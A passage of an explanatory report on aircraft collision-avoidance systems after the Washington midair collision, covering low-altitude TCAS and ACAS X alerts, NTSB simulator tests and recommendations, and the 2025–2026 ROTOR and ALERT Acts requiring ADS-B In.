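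Nuisance advisories are a stronger objection. If TCAS's present RA thresholds for 1,000 to 2,350 feet applied lower down, two aircraft closing at 200 knots could trigger an RA when 0.8 nautical miles apart. Many of the 390 close passes a month near Washington were within that distance and well within the 600-foot vertical separation limit. Not all would have produced an RA, because some aircraft were moving apart and some were already high enough to receive RAs. But even a small share would regularly interrupt operations at a busy airport, and a climb RA on final approach means abandoning the landing.

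An abandoned landing has its own risks. The airliner has to climb away near other arrivals and departures, and on runway 33 its crew would have to watch for aircraft taking off from runway 1. The NTSB's tests with two PSA crews in a CRJ700 simulator give some idea of the workload. The pilots rated it from 1 (insignificant) to 10 (so high that they had to abandon tasks):

| Task | Crew 1, captain / first officer | Crew 2, captain / first officer |
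|---|---|---|
| Approach to runway 1 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 |
| Circling to runway 33, with radio traffic | 4.5 / 3.5 | 5 / 7 |
| The same, with a TA | 5 / 4 | 7 / 7 |

A rating of 7 meant the workload was not tolerable. When the traffic advisory (TA) sounded, the second crew's captain looked for the traffic, found that the aircraft was too high on the approach and decided to abandon the landing. The first crew's captain saw only the river ahead and looked to the right because he already knew how the accident had happened. Both crews knew a TA was coming, and the simulator did not reproduce that night's gusty wind.

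Two crews are too few to establish how pilots would cope, and the test covered TAs rather than RAs. The test can support either side of the argument. An extra alert at this point adds work when pilots have little capacity to spare. But after a TA, pilots have to search for an aircraft, judge its path and decide what to do, while an RA to climb gives them one manoeuvre that they already practise.

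The case for lowering the limit is stronger for ACAS Xa than for TCAS II, because ACAS Xa reduced the risk further in the simulations and is meant to produce fewer alerts. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to evaluate lower limits for ACAS X and to require them only if it could show they were safe. The evaluation would need to count unnecessary RAs in ordinary approaches at many airports, as well as replay accidents. A limit that prevented one collision in several decades but caused abandoned landings every day might not make flying safer.

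### Recommendations and changes at the airport

The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the accident to separate helicopters from other aircraft. On 11 March 2025 the NTSB urged it to close the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport whenever aircraft were landing on runway 33 or taking off from runway 15, the same runway in the opposite direction. Three days later the FAA removed that stretch from its charts. It also prohibited the use of these and two other runway directions during certain helicopter operations. The NTSB judged that this went further than it had asked. Its second urgent recommendation, for an alternative helicopter route, was still open when it published its final report.

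The final report added 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. Several concern the equipment on aircraft:

- Require ADS-B In, with alerts that pilots can hear, wherever ADS-B Out is already compulsory.
- Install ACAS X on new aircraft and retrofit those that now have to carry TCAS.
- Add spoken directions to TAs and show on the display which way other aircraft are heading.
- Finish the ACAS Xr standard and require the system on helicopters in the airspace around the busiest airports.

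Other NTSB recommendations would reduce the need for a last-second alert. The NTSB wanted helicopter routes that stay clear of approach and departure paths, and charts that show airline pilots where those routes are. It also asked for conflict alerts that show controllers how serious a conflict is, and for a way to warn people when one radio transmission blocks another. Such a warning might have prompted the controller to repeat "pass behind".

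### The bills in Congress

For years the FAA had encouraged aircraft owners to install ADS-B In but had not required it. Some airlines had installed it, including American Airlines on more than 300 Airbus A321s. But no certified ADS-B In equipment existed for the CRJ700 at the time of the accident, so a requirement needs to give manufacturers time to get equipment certified as well as give owners time to install it.

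The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act on 17 December 2025. The bill would require ADS-B In and restrict military flights without ADS-B Out, according to *Senate Clears ROTOR Act* (2025) by AAAE, an association of airport executives. AAAE later reported in *House Passes ALERT Act with PAPA Provisions* that the House narrowly rejected the bill in February 2026, after the Pentagon objected. The victims' families supported the bill.

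On 14 April the House passed its own, broader ALERT Act by 396 votes to 10. The NTSB had objected to an earlier version, but the one that passed required nearly all aircraft required to have ADS-B Out to carry and operate ADS-B In as well by 31 December 2031, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *The ROTOR Act and the ALERT Act* (2026). The bill also had sections on the inhibit altitude of ACAS Xa, upgrades to collision avoidance systems, and systems for helicopters, according to its text in the Congressional Record, *Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026).

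Negotiators from the two chambers settled the civilian requirements first. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reported on 18 November that they were still discussing the military provisions. The negotiators announced a complete agreement on 7 December. It keeps the 2031 deadline and applies to commercial, business, military and private aircraft that are already required to have ADS-B Out (Walsh, 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*). Larger aircraft would need systems built into the cockpit.

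The agreement would also narrow the military's exemption from broadcasting its position. Routine flights, flights to maintain pilots' proficiency and flights carrying other federal officials would no longer qualify, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). PAT25's evaluation flight would apparently not have been exempt. The FAA would have a year to revise its regulations and agreements, and would have to review the exceptions every year.

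The agreement directs the FAA to prepare a plan for advancing the ACAS X collision avoidance system, including protection at low altitude, but does not require its use. If Congress went no further, an airliner crew in the same position in 2032 should hear about the helicopter much sooner but might still receive no instruction to avoid it.

The sponsors announced the agreement on 7 December 2026. Before it could become law, the House and Senate still had to pass the final text, probably as part of a government funding bill, and the president had to sign it.
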